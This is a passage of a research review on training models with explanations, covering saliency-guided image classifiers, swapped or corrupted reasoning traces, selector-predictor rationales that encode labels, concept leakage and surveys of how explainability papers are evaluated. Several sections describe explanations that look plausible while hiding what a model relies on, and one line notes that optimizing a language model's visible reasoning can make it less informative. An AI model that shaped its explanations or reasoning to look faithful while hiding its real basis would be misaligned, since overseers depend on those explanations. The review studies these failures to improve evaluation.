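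Poor data may explain some of the earlier failures. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these networks receive a list of objects from a detection program instead of the photograph itself, and the program often misses or misidentifies the relevant objects. If it labels a cow as something else, a cue can't teach the network to use the cow. In their version of GQA, only 30% of training questions came with all the relevant information.

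Reich and Schultz added the missing information during training and corrected the cues. They tested the networks under shifted answer frequencies, on questions for which the program had detected everything relevant. On these questions, the gain from VisFIS rose from 1.7 points to 6.3, and HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. When the researchers kept the added information but chose the cues by location alone, which also marks irrelevant objects nearby, VisFIS scored 66.4% instead of 68.8%, so more accurate cues made the network more accurate. On VQA-HAT, however, the corrections did not consistently help. The objects in that dataset have sparser labels, and its questions often require common sense.

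### Higher accuracy without better saliency maps

Even if the content of an explanation matters, accuracy may improve for a different reason than researchers expect. They usually think the explanation makes the model more accurate by moving its attention to the right features. If so, the models whose attributions improve most should also generalize best.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019, later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR). In one task, classifiers had to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source, and in the test, 90% came from the other. In a second task, on pneumonia, the researchers reversed the relation between the disease and the direction from which the X-ray was taken between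 training and test.

The experiments compared several ways of using masks that mark the relevant region. For pneumonia, the masks were boxes around the affected areas. For enlarged hearts, they were simply circles that excluded the film's edges. "Masked" training scrambles the pixels outside the mask. ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's internal activity for the original film and for the scrambled version. GradMask and RRR, the method of Ross and colleagues, penalize gradients outside the mask.

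The table shows the score on the test films and the overlap between the mask and the pixels with the largest gradients. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and an overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Heart, score | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, score | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
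| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Most methods improved the scores, but better attributions did not reliably come with better generalization. For enlarged hearts, masked training had the highest score but slightly less overlap than ordinary training. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the score from far below chance to 0.68 while its overlap fell, and GradMask had the best overlap but scored no better than chance. When the source or the direction was unrelated to the disease in both training and test, the masks helped little or not at all, and some methods did much worse.

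In an artificial dataset, where a small box in the corner of the image revealed the answer, overlap and accuracy did rise together. The shortcuts in real films may not all be in one place. A network can also learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets and strong shifts. They did not train with randomly placed masks, so their experiment tests the explanation for why masks help but not whether the position of the masks mattered.

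Unfaithful saliency maps could also produce this result, because a change in such a map is weak evidence of a change in what the network uses. Ying and colleagues found some support for this in 4 million predictions by their networks. Across whole networks, agreement between attributions and human cues was only weakly related to accuracy (correlation 0.14). Among individual predictions with the most faithful explanations, however, accuracy rose from about 12.5% where agreement was lowest to about 90% where it was highest. Among those with the least faithful explanations, agreement was essentially unrelated to accuracy. These are correlations, so they don't prove that better attributions caused the correct answers.

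### Reasoning traces from the wrong maze

Written reasoning is harder to test because ordinary language is ambiguous, and researchers may disagree about whether a step is right. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using mazes on 30-by-30 grids, which a standard search algorithm called A* solves. The A* trace lists each cell the algorithm considers or finishes with, along with the cell's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. A program can therefore check every step of a trace that a model writes.

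The researchers trained small language models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned to output only the path. Others learned to write the A* trace and then the path. For the control, they swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze had its own correct path but another maze's trace.

They trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, and tested on that type and four others. They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on a great deal of text, using 50,000 mazes and traces written in English. The table shows the percentage of correct paths.

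| Test mazes | Small, paths only | Small, correct traces | Small, swapped traces | Qwen3-8B, paths only | Qwen3-8B, correct traces | Qwen3-8B, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Depth-first (long corridors) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Drunkard's walk (caves) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
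| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Learning to write traces helped the small models greatly, even when the training traces came from the wrong mazes. Models trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, but they usually found a path through Wilson mazes.

Swapped traces worked even better when the researchers trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. Accuracy on new mazes of that type was 89.1% with swapped traces and 56.2% with correct ones, and on caves it was 95.4% and 62.1%. Swapped traces also gave higher accuracy when the researchers repeated the training from different initial weights, although the gaps were smaller.

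In another experiment, with 50,000 Wilson mazes, the researchers swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of them swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. When they swapped all of them, accuracy rose to at least the level reached with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible reason is that a model can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but not traces that are sometimes useful.

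The results for Qwen3-8B are different. Training on paths alone raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 99.7%, while training with swapped traces raised it to 98.0%. Compared with training on paths alone, swapped traces lowered accuracy on four of the five types of maze. On depth-first mazes, correct traces added 21 points and swapped ones added nothing, as one would expect if the content mattered. Valmeekam and colleagues still describe the results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because accuracy with swapped traces was much higher than before training. They suspect that Qwen3-8B had already learned to solve mazes and only needed to learn the format of the answer.

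Even for the small models, swapping doesn't remove everything a model might learn from a trace. Each swapped trace is still a valid search of some maze from the same generator, so it shows which cells are neighbors and how distances change from step to step. The experiment shows that the trace doesn't have to describe the problem being solved, but it doesn't separate the effects of format, general knowledge about mazes and the extra computation involved in writing any trace. Mazes are also a narrow domain with an exact notation, unlike most questions people ask language models.

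### Wrong traces for questions in ordinary language

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar experiment with questions about short texts. Each training trace named the type of question and the fact needed to answer it. In the control's training data, both were wrong but the final answer was still right. The table shows percent accuracy after training.

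| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

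Correct traces clearly improved accuracy in only one case, Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO QA. Wrong traces produced about three quarters of that gain. In the other cases, correct traces helped little or not at all, and wrong traces sometimes lowered accuracy substantially, by more than 10 points for Llama-3.2-1B on bAbI QA.

Bhambri and colleagues also found that training on long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave most of the models their highest accuracy. But when 100 participants rated, on a five-point scale, how well different kinds of trace helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, R1's traces scored 3.31 and the short, correct traces scored 4.86.

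Regularization may play a part in language models too. The reliability gain that Zhu and colleagues found included a smaller calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They attribute this error to overfitting during fine-tuning, so reducing it doesn't show that a model has learned the reasoning in the rationales.

### Why false explanations hurt only sometimes

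False explanations seem to do little harm when the model can ignore them, and more when its answer has to depend on them. The network can ignore false cues in HINT, which only adjusts how sensitive it is to different regions and has cues for few of the questions. The small maze models could also ignore a trace that was always irrelevant. VisFIS, however, hides the regions that the cues mark as unimportant, so random cues train the network to answer without the evidence it needs.

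Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged reasoning traces in several ways before training Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 of them. These are average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training on traces | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Leading to wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
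| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps from other traces inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Their results with corrupted digits don't quite support this. If 70% of digits are replaced by random ones from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% left alone and 7% restored by chance), and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model can learn the right arithmetic from such data because the errors don't favor any particular wrong digit. When all the digits are random, the correct digit is no more common than any other, and accuracy collapses. Partial corruption is therefore a weak control, because much of the content can survive it.

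Shuffling the steps erased the whole gain, but swapping the maze traces erased none of it for the small models. A swapped trace still makes sense from one step to the next. A model trained on shuffled steps learns to write steps that don't follow from each other, and it then has to produce its answer after them.

Even traces that lead to the right answer can be harmful to train on. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on reasoning written by a model that already knew the answer was worse than training on reasoning written without it. The researchers split 935 traces written with the answer by whether it appeared in the first fifth, and the 438 in which it did caused most of the harm. The two groups also differed somewhat in problem difficulty, but the finding makes sense because a model that learns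 to state the answer early must do so on new problems before it has worked anything out.

Some controls alter the rationale when a model is used, instead of during training. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave language models finished rationales and found that shuffling the sentences had little effect on accuracy. Even with all the words in random order, the models did much better than without a rationale. The words alone can evidently indicate the answer when the reasoning has already been done. This is compatible with the harm from shuffling steps in training, because there the model has to write the reasoning itself.

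A control must also be able to contradict the proposed explanation. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) paired each rationale with a claim chosen at random from eight possibilities, and accuracy fell to about one in eight. The researchers conclude that their model uses the content of the rationales. But if the random claim also serves as the correct answer in scoring, any model's accuracy would fall to that level, whether or not it uses the rationales. A more informative control would give the model a rationale from another example and score the model's answer against the original correct answer.

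## Whether training on explanations makes them more faithful

Rewarding a model during training for explanations that match human rationales usually makes its explanations match them better. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), people judged that a text classifier's explanations supported its decisions better when it had been trained with human rationales. Such training makes explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

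One reason to doubt that training on explanations makes them more faithful is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. In the X-ray example, the training loss rewards saliency maps that highlight the lungs. That loss can fall because the classifier has come to rely on the lungs, or because the map has moved while the classifier's decisions have stayed much the same.

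### A benchmark with three shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel tested for this difference. They pasted pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothes, shoes and bags, onto photographs from another dataset, and trained networks to classify the items into ten types. Each training set had one type of shortcut: a colored square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a color tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images, compared with 10% by chance. The rationale was the item's exact outline.

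The researchers trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, from scratch. They also trained a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested the four objectives of VisFIS, Ying and colleagues' method, separately and together. Here, Sufficiency rewards the model for predicting the right label when only the item is visible, and Uncertainty rewards it for giving all labels equal probability when the item is covered. Invariance penalizes attribution outside the item's outline, and Alignment rewards attribution maps that resemble the outline.

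They then measured four things. Robustness is accuracy on test images with randomly assigned shortcuts. Reliance is accuracy on images that show only the item, minus accuracy on images that show only the shortcut. Plausibility is the share of attribution that falls on the item. Fidelity comes from a removal test with n steps:

score = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the network still predicts its original label after i steps of removing the highest-scoring pixels first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way, but removing the lowest-scoring pixels first. The cubed factor gives the early steps the most weight, so a map scores well if removing its highest-scoring pixels soon changes the prediction but removing its lowest-scoring ones doesn't.

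### What improved

Without guidance, the networks used the shortcuts. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same correlation and fell on images with random shortcuts.

Sufficiency improved robustness most, by up to 4.8 points on average. It worked best for the squares and for strongly correlated backgrounds, because cutting out the item removes these shortcuts. It helped less with the tint, which also colors the item. Invariance and Alignment raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 points. Uncertainty rarely helped, and no objective made a notable difference when the training images had no shortcut.

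These accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers report results for each objective at the weight λ that gave it the highest accuracy with random shortcuts. Choosing λ by another measure could change which objective looked best.

The gains in plausibility also depended on the explanation method. Invariance and Alignment used plain gradients during training, and the improvement carried over to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also use gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. If the networks had come to rely much more on the item, one would expect these methods to show that too.

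The training objectives had no consistent effect on fidelity. Invariance and Alignment sometimes raised it for ResNet18's gradient-based maps, while Sufficiency often lowered it. When backgrounds matched the item 95% of the time, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more robust and more reliant on the item, yet fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. Training raised fidelity more often for the vision transformer, whose scores started lower in several settings, but no objective was consistently best.

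### When only fidelity fell

The most revealing case is ResNet18 trained on images with a colored square that matched the item 95% of the time. Training with all four objectives together raised its accuracy on images with random squares. It also became better at recognizing the item alone and worse at guessing the label from the square alone, and its maps moved onto the item. The training succeeded by these three measures, but fidelity fell across the explanation methods.

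The researchers think this happened because the training changed the maps more than it changed the network. Before the training, the maps marked the square, which was implausible but faithful because the network was using it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the square accounted for 90% of the network's decision and 90% of the attribution. If training reduces these shares to 50% and 20%, the network relies less on the shortcut and the map looks better, but the map now understates the square's role by 30 percentage points. Anyone who uses the map to check the network for shortcuts is then more likely to be misled.

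The removal test may also be partly responsible. Sufficiency trains the network on images in which most pixels have been replaced by a plain color. A network trained this way may keep its prediction even when important pixels are removed, which lowers the score of a correct map. The results were similar when the researchers added noise to the pixels instead of replacing them, so training on the plain color can't be the whole explanation. The researchers ask whether such tests suit networks trained with explanations.

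The benchmark is also simpler than real data, where shortcuts are harder to separate from the evidence a model should use. The researchers used only plain gradients as the training signal, and they did not tune the weights of the four objectives jointly, so the combination might do better with further work.

### VisFIS and the faithfulness scores

Ying and colleagues found that agreement with human cues went together with accuracy only where explanations were faithful, but this doesn't mean that their training made explanations faithful. The table shows results for CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes. Accuracy is measured under shifted answer frequencies. Agreement is the rank correlation with human cues, times 100. Sufficiency (lower is better) and comprehensiveness (higher is better) are ERASER scores in percentage points.

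| Training | Accuracy | Agreement | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 28.8 | 34.7 | 47.6 |
| Hiding random regions | 39.1 | 17.3 | −5.3 | 22.5 |
| Sufficiency objective | 40.9 | 16.3 | −6.7 | 26.5 |
| Alignment objective | 41.6 | 37.2 | 26.9 | 35.2 |
| Sufficiency and Uncertainty | 41.5 | 23.4 | −5.2 | 37.2 |
| All four objectives | 43.8 | 22.7 | −0.3 | 29.5 |

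The most accurate version agreed less with human cues than ordinary training did. Every other version in the table has a better sufficiency score than ordinary training but a worse comprehensiveness score, so neither ordinary training nor the alternatives are clearly more faithful. Ying and colleagues conclude that training with explanations generally did not improve faithfulness, except when Sufficiency and Uncertainty were used together, which gave the best combination of the two scores. But these objectives train the network to stay confident when it sees only the important regions and to lose confidence without them, which is nearly what the two scores measure.

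Hiding random regions during training, which uses no human cues, improved the sufficiency score almost as much as the Sufficiency objective did. Much of the objective's improvement therefore came from training on incomplete images, which supports the doubt about removal tests.

In VisFIS, Alignment added 4.8 points of accuracy, more than Sufficiency did, whereas in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* it added little. The VisFIS networks received a short list of detected objects instead of pixels, and the test changed how often each answer occurred instead of removing a visual shortcut. Either difference could explain the different results.

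Ying and colleagues also tested whether scores for how much a network relies on the right regions help predict which networks will do well on shifted data. Accuracy on ordinary test data alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted data. Combining it with these scores gave a correlation of 0.852, so the scores did not improve the prediction.

### Changing one layer's attention

An explanation can improve without a matching change in the model if the training loss covers only part of the model. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz showed this for text in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024). They trained a classifier on sentences from film reviews and penalized differences between its top-layer attention weights and human highlights. They then examined the classifier with attribution methods they had not used in training.

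The table shows how well three methods recovered the human highlights, where 50 is random and 100 is perfect. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and DecompX follows each word's contribution through the network. The last column is the F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, on full-length film reviews from another dataset.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | DecompX | F1, other reviews |
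|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Strict limit on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 |

The penalty more than doubled the score for top-layer attention but hardly changed the scores for the other two methods. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifier satisfied the penalty in its top layer while the lower layers kept using other words. Someone who looked only at the top layer would have concluded that the classifier now relied on the highlighted words, and the better F1 score would have seemed to confirm it.

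In another version, the researchers required attention rollout to match the highlights closely. The explanations from all three methods then moved closer to the highlights, which suggests that the classifier relied more on the highlighted words. But its F1 score fell, both on the other reviews and on ordinary test sentences (from 94.4 to 91.1). Greater reliance on the highlighted words therefore can't explain the earlier improvement. These results come from one language model and one task, and a looser requirement might have lowered the scores less, since words outside the highlights can be informative.

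### Targets from physics

Training on explanations can make them more faithful. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained networks to find the tip of a crack in aluminum from measurements of how the metal's surface had shifted. The explanation maps of ordinary networks often highlighted the path of the crack, where the measurements contain artifacts. They trained other networks to produce maps that match the stress field around the tip, calculated from a standard formula in fracture mechanics. As a control, they trained a third set to highlight the corners of the image.

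They trained ten networks for each target. The deletion score is the area under the deletion curve, so lower is better. The last column shows how often the output was a single connected patch on data from a different kind of specimen.

| Target | Prediction loss | Deletion score, before | Deletion score, after | Single patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, on or off | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 94% |
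| Stress field, graded | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 67% |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 78% |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 85% |
| None | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 86% |

Both stress targets improved the deletion score and the predictions, but the corner targets made the deletion score worse. The corner networks trained for just as long, so the improvement must depend on the target. This is likely because the stress field shows where the tip is, so a network can reduce both parts of the loss by using it. In the clothing images, however, the shortcuts remained useful for prediction throughout training, and the two parts of the loss conflicted.

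More faithful maps did not guarantee better results on new specimens. The graded target had the best deletion score but the fewest single patches. The single-patch measure doesn't account for whether the patch is in the right place. Talies and colleagues report each network at the point in training where its predictions were best, so the numbers reflect its potential more than its typical performance. They acknowledge that few tasks have such a well-understood target.

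### Rationales that encode the label

Some models are designed to produce an explanation with each answer. One network, the selector, picks out a few features of the input, called the rationale. A second network, the predictor, receives only those features and gives the answer, so the rationale may seem certain to be faithful.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that training a selector and a predictor together can produce explanations that hide how the decision was made. They tested L2X, which trains the two networks this way, on images of handwritten digits. With just one selected pixel per image, the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. A single pixel contains almost no information about which digit it belongs to, but its position can serve as a code. The selector sees the whole image, so it can recognize a 7 and pick a pixel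 that it uses only for 7s, and the predictor learns what that position means. The selected pixel is all the predictor uses, but it doesn't explain how the selector recognized the digit.

Jethani and colleagues prove that such codes are optimal for methods that train both networks together and penalize the number of selected features. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature. The digit images have 784 pixels and only ten classes, more than enough pixels for such a code.

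Their evaluation method, EVAL-X, detected the code because its separate predictor learns only from randomly selected pixels. That predictor identified 11.4% of the digits correctly from the same pixels, barely better than guessing. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, accuracy with L2X's selections fell from 75.0% to 54.0% in the same test.

Selectors can also leave out a feature that matters. In artificial data where one feature determined which of two rules applied, three methods that train the selector and predictor together selected that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases. The predictor could work without it because the selector's choice of other features indicated which rule applied.

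Jethani and colleagues' solution, REAL-X, also trains the predictor on random selections. It always selected the deciding feature, and on the digits it scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. A good EVAL-X score is to be expected, since REAL-X trains its predictor the same way as EVAL-X. As a separate check, two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays. REAL-X averaged 1.08 and L2X 3.57, but the radiologists judged whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, not whether the network had used them properly.

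Optimizing the visible reasoning of a language model can also make that reasoning less informative.

### Concepts that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predict the label from those concepts. The concept scores can also carry hidden information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 for crows and 0.8 for ravens. A user reads "yes" in both cases, but the model can use the difference to tell the species apart when it predicts the label.

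*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the label. Task leakage means that the representation reveals more about the label than the true value does (I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)). Leakage between concepts means that the representation reveals more about another concept than the true value does.

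Shuffling the concepts can reveal leakage, because a model that uses their meaning should then do no better than guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this test and finds strong leakage in an earlier model that takes its concepts from continuous scores, but none in its own. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimates the extra information directly and reports task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for the worst of four designs and 0.002 for the best. But the best design scored so well because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts explain almost nothing about the prediction.

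Rounding each concept's score to yes or no before the second stage removes the information in the decimals. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an improvised bottleneck, and notes that the richer concept representations researchers introduced to raise accuracy tend to leak more information. But rounding doesn't ensure that the model recognizes a concept from the right part of the image.

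Espinosa Zarlenga objects to eliminating leakage altogether, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model that has no concept for scales will struggle to identify reptiles unless its other concepts carry extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to predict well even when a user replaces all the concept scores with the correct values. A radiologist could then correct a concept and expect the diagnosis to improve, even with some leakage.

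This may preserve accuracy and make corrections useful, but the user still can't work out the prediction from the list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list is incomplete, no model can fully explain its predictions, whether or not the model leaks. That seems too generous to leaky models. If the second stage uses only the yes-or-no values that the user sees, the user can at least check that stage by repeating it, though the model may be less accurate.

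## What papers report now and how an accuracy gain should be reported

Control explanations, independent tests of faithfulness and studies with people all take extra work. Several research groups have counted how many papers include them.

### What surveys of papers found

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They selected abstracts that contained words such as "explainable" or "interpretability". They then used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which papers were mainly about explaining models, and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 that remained. Of these papers, 77% had a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% reported a user study, and 11% gave a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve.

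The questions covered only what each paper claims, so the 56% would include a paper that reports a single removal test as a test of faithfulness.

To check the language model, the researchers compared 25 randomly chosen answers with their own and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The sample also has only about one answer for each of the 20 questions, too few to show which ones the model answered reliably. Wrong "yes" answers matter most for questions where the right answer is rarely "yes". If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without a user study, 12% of papers would be counted as having one even if none did. The error rate for that question is probably much lower because user studies are easy to recognize, but deciding what counts as a formal definition takes judgment.

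According to the survey, 76% of papers demonstrate a concrete downstream impact of explainability. The survey question gave "improving model performance" as an example of such an impact, along with debugging models and finding spurious correlations. A paper on explanation-guided learning could therefore count even if its only result was a more accurate classifier, so the 76% doesn't show how often explanations helped anyone understand a model.

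Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. In 33% of them, the only evidence was selected examples that looked reasonable. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% had a user study, though the two groups overlap. Fewer than a quarter of the papers with user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field of application. Over the period, the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with examples alone fell, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

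A quantitative evaluation may still provide little information about the model. Of the papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues distinguish, often coherence, also called plausibility.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest share of papers that test explanations with people, 0.7%. The researchers searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the last decade. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The researchers read those 253 and found that 128 had tested an explanation method with people.

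| Survey | Papers | With a study of people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers on new methods, twelve conferences | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers, three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers, all fields in Scopus | 0.7% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. Suh and colleagues assumed that the roughly 18,000 papers they did not read had no study with people. Their list of phrases also left out "user study", so a paper that described its experiment only in those words would not have been among the 253. The 0.7% is therefore a minimum. They acknowledge that such a search is imprecise, and point out that ten times as many would still be only 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also applied their questions to papers from CVPR and ACL, conferences on computer vision and on language, and found user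 studies in about one in five, so all of these counts are well below half.

Suh and colleagues read the papers and removed 16 that were off topic. Of the remaining 237, 109 had no test with people, although their abstracts contained phrases that suggested one. Some authors claimed that a system was explainable to people because they had trained it on data from people, and others because its output matched human annotations. Suh and colleagues counted neither as validation. They argue that a model's performance is not enough evidence when a paper's central claim is that its method is "explainable".

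The studies that involved people were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. In many, researchers just asked participants whether an output was explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained obvious errors.

### What people who use explanations do

In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of 34 researchers and practitioners did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Most of the 34 worked at universities. The results leave out nine other respondents who used only models that are interpretable by design.

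To check whether explanations were correct, 44.1% of respondents said they had compared them with expert knowledge, which again tests plausibility. About 35% had used a quantitative measure and 12% a user study. Almost a quarter had not checked at all, and most of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Ease of use (53%) and popularity (47%) were more common reasons for choosing a method than rigorous research (29%).

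The researchers warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. This could make the favorable answers too favorable, but its effect on the 44.1% is harder to predict. Enthusiasts may know more than other users about checking explanations, or they may have thought more about how hard it is. Even with a random sample of 34 people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The survey shows that many users have this problem but gives only a rough idea of how many.

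### Should definitions come before methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should have decided what its methods should achieve before producing them. They want researchers to prioritize definitions, the properties explanations should have, evaluation and practical use. They don't ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they mainly criticize methods that supposedly help users, not research that studies the inside of models for its own sake.

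*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) is one co-author's personal account of how the argument began. In 2023, several of the researchers organized a workshop on practical applications of explanations but received few papers about applications. One paper, on improving the manufacture of solar cells, stood out. Srinivas asks whether explanation methods let people do anything that would be hard without them, and is unsure.

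*Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report of a 2025 seminar on evaluation, summarizes a review by Timo Speith that found nearly 250 proposed properties for judging explainable systems in 160 publications. Researchers can therefore choose among many scores when they want to show that their method is good.

The opposing view is that agreement on definitions may come after methods, as in deep learning. Researchers there discovered network designs and training procedures that worked, and the theory behind them is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that explanations lack the clear signal of success that deep learning had, so more methods may only add to the confusion. Another objection is that current methods are too flawed to deserve a theory, and that researchers should discard them and try others. The reply is that foundations also include goals and tests for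 methods that nobody has invented yet.

The field's history gives some support to both sides. Adebayo and colleagues could test whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned only because others had already invented the maps. But people had been relying on some of these maps without knowing that they barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. It seems reasonable to require a paper proposing a method to make a claim that an experiment could refute, but not to require a general theory of explanation first. Srinivas similarly says that a good paper may lack some of the elements the group recommends, except perhaps testable claims.

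Accuracy gives explanation-guided learning the kind of clear signal that other work on explanations lacks. Srinivas hopes for a benchmark that would do for explanations what ImageNet did for computer vision, so that everyone would accept a higher score as progress. Accuracy can't be that benchmark, because a field that adopted it would reward better classifiers whether or not anyone could explain them.

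### Three claims and the evidence for each

A paper on training with explanations may claim that the model is better, that its explanations are better, or that people understand the model better, and each of these claims needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model is better | Higher accuracy on new data than the same model without explanations, over several training runs | Saliency maps that look more sensible |
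| The explanations are better | A higher score on a test of faithfulness that was not part of the training objective | Higher accuracy, or closer agreement with human rationales |
| People understand more | People predict the model's outputs or catch its mistakes more often than people with no explanation or a control explanation | Higher ratings for satisfaction, trust or understanding |

The first claim has to specify the data, since a gain at the hospitals that supplied the training films may not hold elsewhere.

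A paper making the second claim should define "better". *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recommends that researchers state whether they want to improve robustness, the evidence the model relies on, the plausibility of its explanations, their fidelity, or some combination. Its experiments support this recommendation, since training that improved robustness and plausibility sometimes lowered fidelity. If a paper claims only that explanations agree better with human rationales, a plausibility score is the right evidence, and the paper should call the result plausibility.

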